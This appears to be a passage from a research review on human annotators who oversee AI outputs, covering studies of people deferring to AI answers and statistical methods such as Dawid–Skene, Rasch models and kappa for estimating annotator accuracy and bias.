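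They should also compare both figures with the same figures for people who have not seen the AI's answer. Questions that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so low accuracy on them does not by itself show that annotators are deferring to the AI.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants in the first experiment had little time and nothing to check the chatbot's answers against. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers who had qualified by doing well on a short version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they stated their confidence, read a full answer by GPT-4 (a 2023 version, right on 36 of the 48), and stated their confidence again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving a final judgement. Half of them also received six research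 questions per item, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

Participants with the research questions got 73% right, and those without got 74%. Hours of paid research had again resulted in lower accuracy than the AI's own 75%.

Recchia and colleagues found that, on average, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. Their notes suggest why. One participant had found nothing "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be right. Another, unable to resolve a legal question, leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

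Failing to find an error is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one. Take an answer with a 75% chance of being right, and a search that exposes a wrong answer with probability d and never casts doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right becomes

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − d)).

An annotator who is 75% confident that an AI's answer is right should become more confident after checking it and finding no error. An expert who would catch four errors in five can then be 94% confident, but a novice who would catch one in five should only rise to 79%.

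A perfectly rational novice would therefore also grow slightly more confident in the errors they missed. But they would lose all confidence in the errors they caught, so their average confidence across many wrong answers would fall from 75% to about 63%. The freelancers' average confidence rose, which supports the researchers' diagnosis of confirmation bias. The evidence is inconclusive because it comes from only 12 wrong answers, and whatever misled GPT-4 on those questions may also mislead people who search the web.

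GPT-4's research questions were not much help. Experts judged that only 39% of them, and 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. People who received the questions became less willing to accept GPT-4's correct answers, but no less willing to accept its wrong ones. Among the first 67 participants, the questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The gap disappeared among the remaining 39, who earned $15 for each correct answer and had different instructions. Confidence in wrong answers also rose in this group, so paying for accuracy did not remove the bias.

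The researchers also recruited ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI output. They averaged 73%, the same as the others, but their scores varied far more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answers without the research questions.

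That second figure is strikingly low. If 48 answers each had an independent 74% chance of being right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 48) = 0.063,

or about 6 points. A spread of 4 points implies that most people got the same questions right and the same ones wrong, as they would if they were all leaning on the same AI. Ten people, whom the researchers did not assign at random, are too few for firm conclusions. But the contrast suggests that an annotator test can lose much of its power to tell strong candidates from weak ones if it shows them an AI's answers.

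### When flagging an error means extra work

Many labelling teams save money by having a model suggest each label and asking annotators to accept or correct it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. For each table, the worker had to say whether a figure shown next to it, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, which let them control the errors.

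The researchers varied three things at random. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, to see whether first impressions of the AI would last. Half the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they called a figure wrong, while the others only had to flag it. Half of all workers could win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%. They then measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

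First impressions made no difference, and neither did the bonus, though it was small and most people could expect not to earn it. Workers who had the extra work of supplying a correct value flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

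In terms of signal detection theory, the extra work seems to have made the workers more reluctant to object, while leaving them about equally good at telling right figures from wrong ones. A form that requires a written explanation for rejections but not for approvals could have the same effect, which would be a serious flaw in a safety audit. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging takes no more work than approving.

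Attitudes to AI also mattered. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six survey questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate. Sceptics flagged more figures, both incorrect and correct. Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity.

Sceptics had an advantage in this task because four of the seven figures were wrong, so the results don't show that developers should hire sceptics for every job. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 65% and wrongly rejects 25%. On these seven tables the sceptic would be more accurate, by 73% to 69%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the enthusiast would be more accurate, by 75% to 70%, although the sceptic would still catch more errors.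 The survey may therefore measure how readily someone objects more than how well they judge.

Workers' knowledge also affected which errors they caught. They caught 82% of the errors that involved a mistyped number and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those they couldn't recognise without understanding the labelling rules. In one table the suggested figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with emissions accounting, and just 21% of workers accepted it. All the workers saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of their mistakes they would have made without them.

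### Assistance that spreads the AI's errors

A larger 2026 comparison of people with and without AI help used newer models. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements on their oversight questions and took the most common answer among three raters as the committee's answer. Some raters worked alone, and others had one of two kinds of help.

In the first kind, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters would not simply pick the answer it was most confident in. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater, who could also change Gemini's answers.

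Neither kind changed overall accuracy much, but both changed which questions people got right. The table compares the committees' answers with those Sonnet and Gemini gave on their own. The figures for questions the AI got right are calculated from the other figures. For example, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of all questions, and Sonnet and the unassisted committees were both right on 49.8%, so the committees were right on 76% (49.8/65.3) of the questions Sonnet got right.

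| | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet's possible answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Committees with AI help corrected a little over half as many of the AI's errors as committees without it. This lowers the best possible result from combining people with the AI. A perfect referee, who always chose the correct answer when either Sonnet or an unassisted committee had it, would score 78%. With assisted committees, the referee would score about 72%, because the committee and Sonnet would both be wrong on more questions.

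When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters often missed the right one. Among those who chose from the list in these cases, only 11% picked the right answer in a task about detecting lies, and 16% in a task about conversations. Choosing at random from three answers would have done better. The raters couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so its rationales may have persuaded them, or the same features of the question may have misled both Sonnet and the raters.

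Gemini's method was meant to leave the difficult parts to people, but in practice the raters mostly reviewed answers that Gemini had already filled in. On questions about different cultures, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions.

The effects varied greatly between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points on factual questions, which the assistant had to answer without searching the web. Raters judging detailed plans for a household robot recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Their accuracy on safe plans rose with help, so the help seems to have made them more willing to approve plans.

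One example shows how a plausible rationale can mislead. Raters chose between two nearly identical replies about music and hormones, one of which ended with a question about a film the user had watched. The user had preferred that reply, and so did all three unassisted raters. Sonnet's rationale described the question as unprompted, and Gemini's described it as irrelevant. All six raters who saw these comments chose the other reply. The film had probably come up earlier in the conversation, but neither the raters nor the AI were shown that part, so the comments were reasonable given the text the AI had.

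Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They ran the three conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026 and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, and a few careful raters among them could account for much of the apparent effect. The same pattern appeared with two kinds of help and two AI models, which makes deference a likely but unproven explanation.

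The team also found two errors in its own data that other testers could easily make. On the factual questions, leftover ratings from an earlier system meant that the unassisted committees averaged about seven members and the assisted ones three. If each member is right 70% of the time, independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%, so a difference in committee size can be mistaken for an effect of AI. On the cultural questions, the software that read the answers discarded 26% of the unassisted raters' responses because of their formatting, but almost none from the raters with Gemini's help, who used a more restrictive form. This second error produced most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on those questions.

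An earlier experiment gave a milder result. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two likeliest answers from GPT-5-mini on the questions where it was least confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. People had answered only 28% of these questions correctly without help, so there were fewer correct answers for a wrong suggestion to change. A wrong suggestion can also be useful if it is close to the truth or points to the relevant part of a long text.

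Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into smaller ones, but this didn't help detect deception. When asked to divide up a conversation in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, the model produced questions about the topic, such as whether some gardening advice was sound, and none about whether the AI was being deceptive. To avoid this, Shi and colleagues had their model state the overall goal first.

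### Showing the evidence without the verdict

An AI can also gather information and leave the conclusion to the annotator. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers' AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote.

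The researchers kept the AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and asked people to judge the other 280 sentences. On these sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers then divided raters into ten groups, one without help and nine that saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

Search results with quoted evidence, but no reasoning or verdict, were the only kind of help that significantly raised accuracy on these sentences. Where the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw the evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. Where the verdict was wrong, the evidence did no detectable harm, and the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%.

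Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing two opposing sets of arguments avoided this harm but brought no benefit. This version gave raters at least twice as much to read as any other, and many may have ignored the arguments.

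Combining evidence-assisted majority votes on the uncertain sentences with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone. But Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the 91.3% may be somewhat too high.

This arrangement also misses errors the AI makes confidently. The AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people checked. The other 125 were confident errors that no person saw, so even perfect raters could have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. This is a serious gap for safety, because an overseer needs to catch an AI that is confidently wrong.

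In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A developer who finds that a display helps novices should therefore test it again as they improve.

### Testing an annotator for deference

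To test individual annotators, a developer can mix questions that come with an AI's answer with similar questions that don't, and record each annotator's accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers. Both figures are necessary because, on two-option questions, someone who always rejects the AI's answer corrects all its errors but is wrong whenever the AI is right.

It is hard to include enough wrong answers in the test. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a 48-question test has only 12 wrong answers. For an annotator who truly corrects 37% of the AI's wrong answers, a score based on 12 of them has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to 10 points takes about 90 wrong answers, which means 360 questions at the AI's natural error rate.

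A tester could make half the AI's answers wrong instead. The debate experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues similarly included single-adviser conditions in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. An even split measures both kinds of accuracy equally well, and a judge who always agrees scores only 50%. But as Recchia and colleagues point out, it does not recreate the situation that worries them, in which annotators trust the AI because it is usually right. People who notice that half its answers are wrong will become more suspicious than they would be at work. One compromise is to keep the natural error rate and spread the test over several weeks of ordinary labelling.

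Scoring and pay need care too. The signal detection formulas apply here if correcting a wrong AI answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, the hit rate was 37.5% and the false-alarm rate about 18%, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.6 and a criterion of 0.6. With sensitivity that low and an AI that is right 75% of the time, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is

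ln(0.75 / 0.25) / 0.6 = 1.8.

An annotator with this criterion would accept nearly everything and catch about 6% of the errors. Paying such annotators for overall accuracy would therefore encourage them to stop objecting. A developer who wants errors caught has to reward annotators for catching them and set the penalty for false alarms according to the harm they do.

In another design, annotators answer before seeing the AI's answer and can then change theirs. The tester can count how often they switch from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, and from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. This separates deference from ignorance, because an annotator who was already wrong had no correct answer to abandon. But committing to an answer first may make people think harder, and Shi and colleagues suggest it as a possible remedy for over-reliance. If annotators see the AI's answer straight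 away in their real job, the test could make them look more independent than they are at work.

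## Can an annotator's skill be estimated from the labels alone?

Labels alone are enough to estimate an annotator's skill if annotators mostly make their mistakes independently. Accurate annotators then agree with other people more often than careless ones do, and a statistical model can estimate each person's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. But if many annotators make the same mistakes, the model may rate the worst of them highest, so developers still need some questions with trusted answers.

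### How many gold questions are enough?

The simplest way to estimate an annotator's accuracy is to mix gold questions into the ordinary work and count how many the annotator gets right. If the true accuracy is p and there are n gold questions, the standard error, which is roughly how far the score tends to fall from the true accuracy, is

√[p(1 − p) / n].

For an annotator who is right 80% of the time, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is 8.9 percentage points with 20 questions and 2.8 points with 200. Ten times as many questions make the estimate only about three times as precise.

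Like Meta's 31-question test, a set of 20 gold questions can catch people who guess but cannot reliably rank competent people. With 20 questions, an annotator who is 80% accurate scores at least as well as one who is 90% accurate about a quarter of the time. With 200 questions, this happens about 0.3% of the time.

Gold questions also use up time that annotators could spend on new items. If an annotator has time for 500 items and 200 are gold questions, the developer can estimate the annotator's accuracy well but gets only 300 new labels. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, studies this trade-off for tasks such as estimating prices, where each worker can answer only a limited number of questions.

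A developer with few gold questions can estimate each annotator's accuracy better by pulling their score towards the team's average. Suppose accuracy in a team averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one annotator scores 90%. With 20 gold questions, the best estimate is about 82%, because most of the annotator's lead is probably luck. With 200 questions, it is about 88%. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of ways to model annotators, finds that the most successful models use it.

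### Agreement corrected for chance

When there are no gold questions, developers often report how much annotators agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who both answer "safe" to nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label, then

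κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two AI models sorted about 62,000 responses into two categories and agreed on 97.0% of them, but kappa was only 0.602. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 92%, as would happen if each model put about 4% of the responses in the rarer category. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two native Arabic speakers sorted 1,000 posts about anxiety into several categories. They agreed on only 51.1%, but chance agreement was also much lower, so kappa was 0.378. When the researchers left out every post that either annotator had put in the leftover category, kappa rose to 0.514, so the vague boundary of that category accounted for part of the disagreement.

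Neither raw agreement nor kappa measures accuracy. Suppose two annotators check 100 medical replies, of which half are correct, and both judge by how friendly the reply sounds. They both accept 57 replies and both reject 37, and each accepts three more that the other rejects. They agree on 94% of the replies. Each accepts 60 and rejects 40, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and

κ = (0.94 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.875.

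That is excellent by the usual standards, but if friendliness is unrelated to correctness, each annotator is right only about half the time.

Inel, Draws and Aroyo note in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* that researchers typically treat alpha scores above 0.8 as strong and scores near 0.6 as acceptable. A low score could mean that the task is subjective, the guidelines are poor or the raters are unqualified, and each calls for a different remedy.

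### The Dawid–Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on errors in patient records. They wanted to know how often each observer was wrong when nobody knew the patient's true answer. Their method, which they called "slow but sure", goes back and forth between the labels and the people:

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
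2. Treat these guesses as correct and estimate each annotator's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for every item, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Take one item in step 3 that could be A or B, with equal odds before anyone labels it. An annotator with 90% accuracy says A, and two annotators with 60% accuracy say B. The first label multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each of the others multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The odds of A are therefore

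9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4 to 1,

which is a probability of 0.8, although the majority said B. It would take six annotators with 60% accuracy to outweigh the one with 90%.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true label. This is useful when annotators are reluctant to report flaws, because the method can give their reports more weight than their approvals. Annotator 2 in the signal detection example reported 69% of flawed outputs and 7% of sound ones. A report from this annotator multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.69/0.07, or about 10, while an approval multiplies the odds that the output is sound by only 0.93/0.31, or 3.

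*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators labelling 1,500 items, with three labels per item. When the annotators' error rates depended on the true label, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%. Weighting votes by each annotator's overall reliability did no better than majority voting.

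### Why agreement can reveal accuracy

It may seem circular to judge annotators by labels and labels by annotators. A simple case shows why it can work. Suppose A and B are equally common, each annotator is equally accurate on both, and errors are independent, meaning that one annotator's mistake on an item does not make another's more likely. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, their rate of agreement a₁₂ satisfies

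2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

With three annotators there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. Solving for the first gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

If the accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60%, the first annotator agrees with each of the other two 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The formula gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and the developer can work out that p₁ is 90% without knowing any of the correct answers.

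The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the first annotator 10% accurate and the others 40% accurate. Both solutions fit the labels equally well. Starting from a majority vote usually leads to the better-than-chance solution, so the method depends on annotators being right more often than wrong.

Labels from only two annotators are not enough to estimate each annotator's accuracy, because they provide one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had this problem because only two AI models had classified its code comments. The researchers used 400 human gold labels to set the starting error rates.

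### When annotators make the same mistakes

If annotators are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), and a majority of 21 about 97% of the time. But if they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many annotators there are.

Most teams probably fall in between, because annotators often share biases, such as a preference for long replies. Suppose 20% of items fool everyone, and on the rest each annotator is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is right on 76.6% of items, and adding annotators cannot raise that above 80%. Dawid–Skene does not help with the items that fool everyone. It treats the wrong answers as nearly certain because all the annotators agree on them.

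Shared errors can also reverse the ranking of annotators. In the earlier example with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, suppose the two weaker annotators often make the same mistakes, so that they agree with each other 80% of the time instead of 52%. Their accuracy has not changed, and each still agrees with the expert 58% of the time, but the formula now gives an accuracy of 60% for the expert and 89% for each of them.

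When the expert says A and the others say B, these estimates give A a probability of only about 2%. The true probability is 84%, because the weaker annotators are both wrong on 30% of items and both right on 50%, which makes the odds of A

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 5.4 to 1.

A developer who dismissed the lowest-rated annotator would lose the only good one.

A few gold questions can expose this. If 20% of items fool every annotator, a random set of 20 gold questions contains about four of them on average and has a 99% chance of containing at least one. The developer would see the whole team fail the same questions, although 20 questions are too few to rank individuals. This works only if the people who wrote the gold answers were not fooled too, and they may have been if they also hired the annotators for agreeing with them.

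### Separating ability from difficulty

Dawid–Skene has another weakness, which is that it ignores how hard each item is. An annotator who gets the difficult cases will seem worse than one who gets the easy ones. Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, estimate both. In the simplest, the Rasch model, an annotator with ability θ labels an item of difficulty β correctly with probability

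1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Suppose two annotators both score 80%, one on items of difficulty −1 and the other on items of difficulty 1. Their abilities are 0.39 and 2.39. On items of difficulty 0, the first would be right 60% of the time and the second 92%.

More elaborate versions add properties of the items. The two-parameter model adds discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates strong annotators from weak ones. The three-parameter model also adds a minimum chance of a correct answer, since even someone with no ability gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

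*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) fits all three models without the answer key an exam marker would have. It starts from the majority vote, then alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the annotators' abilities, much as Dawid–Skene does. The six datasets cover photographs, music, film reviews and pairs of sentences, and each has between 20 and 2,571 annotators. The true labels were available, so the researchers also fitted the models with them and compared the results.

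On five of the six datasets, the estimates of ability from the labels alone closely matched those from the true answers. The estimates of difficulty matched less well, and those for guessing matched worst. This is good evidence that labels alone are enough to rank annotators, but only for work that most people get right. The majority vote was correct on 70% to 99% of items in these datasets. If every annotator gave the same wrong answer to an item, these models would estimate that the item was easy, because everyone agreed on it.

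The models did less well at recovering the correct labels. Item response models gave the best results on four of the six datasets, but by small margins. On photographs of similar-looking animals, estimating which species each annotator confused helped, and plain Dawid–Skene also did well.

Wullschleger and colleagues warn that such models may underrate annotators who hold valid minority views. If 90% of a team label a joke harmless, a member of the group it mocks who labels it offensive will get a lower ability score. The models treat every departure from the inferred answer as an error, so they are unsuitable for questions of value.

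### Harsh and lenient raters

Many oversight labels are scores, such as a mark from 1 to 7 for accuracy, and some people mark more harshly than others. The many-facet Rasch model estimates this harshness. For each pair of neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, it sets

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k,

where θ is the quality of the output, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity and τ_k is the threshold for reaching score k. If one rater is equally likely to give an output a 5 or a 6, a rater who is one unit more severe will choose the 6 only 27% of the time when choosing between those two scores.

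In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the model to scores OpenAI had collected for an early study of human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had judged summaries of 639 news articles for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them AI models. Three raters were consistently lenient, and three others tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also seemed to avoid the ends of the scale.

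The correction changed the ranking. The AI model with the highest average score had been trained by ordinary supervised learning. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above it and above the summaries written by people. One of those two had received many of its scores from the severe rater who avoided the ends of the scale.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had no independent measure of quality to show which ranking was right. They also had to fit a separate model for each source, which makes comparisons between sources less certain. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

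The model also works only if raters' assignments overlap. If one group of raters scores only outputs that no one else scores, low scores could mean harsh raters or bad outputs. A developer can avoid this by giving every rater some outputs in common with the others.

*VetScore* (2026) applied the same kind of model to judgements of harm. Annotators rated how dangerous individual claims in AI answers about animal health could be, and their thresholds for each level of harm differed substantially. These models usually assume that a rater's severity stays the same over time. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) drops that assumption, so it would suit cases like Microsoft's search judges, whose scores rose as a session went on.

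The thresholds can reveal a faulty scale even when raters agree. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine AI models answered ten survey questions about possible hate speech. On the question about violence, the models answered similarly (alpha was 0.758), but the thresholds were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably correspond to a more hateful comment.

### Ranking biased annotators with a small gold pool

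Unlike Dawid–Skene and the unsupervised item response models, the method proposed in *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases* (Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky) doesn't start from the assumption that the majority is usually right. It needs a pool of gold items, but the annotators need not have labelled any of them, and no two annotators need to have labelled the same item.

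The researchers define bias as a difference in how often an annotator recognises true cases in two groups. If an annotator deciding who has a high income correctly identifies 95% of high-earning men and 75% of high-earning women, the bias is 20 percentage points. The method ranks annotators by this gap:

1. Train a separate model to imitate each annotator's decisions.
2. Adjust the cut-offs so that, for every annotator and group, the number of positive decisions by the model has the same ratio to the number by the annotator. This is meant to remove bias that the training introduced.
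3. Have each model label the gold pool.
4. Compare its labels with the gold answers, and rank the annotators by the gap between the groups.

Dong and colleagues proved that the ranking is correct if each model has the right mathematical form for the annotator's decisions. They then tested the method on simulated annotators, using four datasets about income, credit, promotion at work and hospital readmission. The gold pool had 400 items from each group.

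The usual alternative is to compare how often an annotator gives each group a positive label. This needs no gold answers, but an annotator can give the right number of positive labels to the wrong people. Suppose 20 of 100 women have a high income, and the annotator labels 20 women as high-income but is right about only 12 of them. The annotator's rate of positive labels matches the true rate, even though they missed 40% of the women with high incomes.

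The simulations included annotators of this kind, who misjudged older women, for example, while selecting both groups at equal rates. Ranking them by selection rate gave a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.48 with the true order of bias, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.84 to 0.98 for the new method. When the annotators instead held one group to a higher standard, both methods worked, and ranking by selection rate was usually slightly more accurate.

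A developer could adapt the method to oversight by comparing long and short replies instead of men and women. An annotator who recognised 90% of the correct long replies but only 70% of the correct short ones would show a bias towards length, even if the rest of the team shared it. But the evidence so far comes from simulated annotators and tabular data. Imitating someone's judgement of free text may be much harder for a model, and any errors in the imitation would distort the ranking.

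### Splitting disagreement into its sources

The methods above mostly assume that each item has one correct label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for checking that assumption by dividing the variation in labels into four parts: item difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, passing influences such as tiredness, and stable differences in how people interpret an item.

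Separating these parts requires unusually rich data. Chew and colleagues used 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers. Two months later, they judged all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

The researchers first counted any departure from the consensus as an error. By this measure, error rates varied more with the item than with the annotator. A typical annotator's error rate on a typical item was about 18%. It rose to about 32% on an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to about 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone.

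They then counted an answer as an error only if the annotator later rejected it. By this measure, error rates varied greatly between annotators but almost not at all between items. The typical error rate was about 7%, compared with about 21% for an annotator one standard deviation worse. Some annotators also accepted certain colleagues' answers more readily than others', even after the researchers allowed for how strict each person was. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different interpretations more than failed attempts to find a single truth.

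Their second measure has a weakness as a test of skill, because it records no errors for someone who is confidently wrong and never reconsiders. Four people are also very few for estimating how much annotators vary. The researchers acknowledge that two annotators may agree consistently because they use the same poor shortcut. The framework can show that disagreement has a pattern, but not whether the pattern comes from values, expertise or bias.

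### Counting people as well as labels

Estimates from labels can look more certain than they are, because one person often supplies hundreds of the labels. If that person is unusually lenient, all those labels are biased in the same direction. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this affects comparisons between AI models.

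The researchers used a dataset in which 123 people had each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, along with two larger datasets on toxic and offensive text. From these they simulated two AI models, one that matched human ratings as closely as another group of raters would, and one whose ratings included 30% random changes. They then checked how many human ratings it took to show that the first model was better. In one version they drew new raters for every conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one, and in another they kept the same raters throughout.

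With 5,000 ratings of the safety conversations, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who the raters were and 0.045 when it accounted for them. When the difference between the models was smaller, at 20% random changes, 25,000 ratings seemed to be enough if the analysis ignored the raters' identities, but even 50,000 were not enough if it accounted for them. In the toxicity data, where the same people rated comments in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

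Pandita and colleagues show that a thousand labels from ten people contain less information than a thousand from a hundred people, so a developer who treats every label as a separate opinion will be too confident in the result. They recommend getting more people to rate each item. Their correction also requires knowing which labels came from the same person, and public datasets often leave that out. The work does not score individual annotators.

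## Do test scores predict who labels well?

Estimating annotators' skill from their labels takes time, and meanwhile the weaker annotators supply some of the data. A short test before hiring would avoid this if its scores predicted who labels well. Studies have found links between test scores and labeling quality that range from barely detectable to very strong. Much of this variation probably comes from how precisely each study measured labeling quality.

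### Reflection scores and shortcuts

Malaviya and colleagues wanted to know whether people who give the tempting answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) also take shortcuts at work. The work in this 2022 study was writing multiple-choice reading questions, not judging AI outputs. The 73 annotators earned $4 for each batch of four questions, which took about 15 minutes, and software recorded their working time and keystrokes. From these records and the questions themselves, the researchers measured six possible shortcuts:

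- spending little time, either in total or relative to the length of the passage
- typing little, or writing short questions
- entering the correct answer as the first option, probably because it was already in mind
- taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage
- reusing the same wording from one question to the next
- copying strings of words from the passage

The researchers averaged each measure over all of an annotator's questions and also combined the measures into a single score. None of these habits proves carelessness. An annotator may think for a long time before typing a short question, or reuse a phrase because it works well. Most annotators took some shortcuts, with 68% in the top quarter for at least one of the six measures, but only 14% for four or more.

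Of the 59 annotators who had written at least five questions, 49 took a numerical and a verbal version of the CRT. Those with lower scores tended to take more shortcuts. Malaviya and colleagues describe the correlations as medium, and the combined score had the strongest. But with 49 people, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.61. For three of the shortcuts, the researchers tried three or four measures and kept the one that correlated best with the CRT, so the link may look weaker in a new group of annotators.

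### Easier questions and weaker models

Annotators who took many shortcuts tended to write worse questions. Malaviya and colleagues tested crude AI models on the questions, such as one that mostly matched words and one that saw only the first and last sentences of the passage. These models did better on those annotators' questions. The researchers also read the questions and found that the same annotators had written more invalid ones and more that a reader could answer by matching words. The other annotators' questions more often required combining several sentences.

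Working fast and typing little were only weakly related to how easily the crude models could answer an annotator's questions. Copying, repetition and the position of the answer predicted this better. A developer who monitors only working time could therefore miss the habits that best predict easy questions.

The researchers also trained a reading model on questions from the third of annotators who took the most shortcuts, and tested it on everyone else's questions. It got 83.4% right, compared with 86.9% for models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen annotators. The gap was similar for four of the six individual shortcuts, but almost disappeared for putting the answer first and for reusing the same wording.

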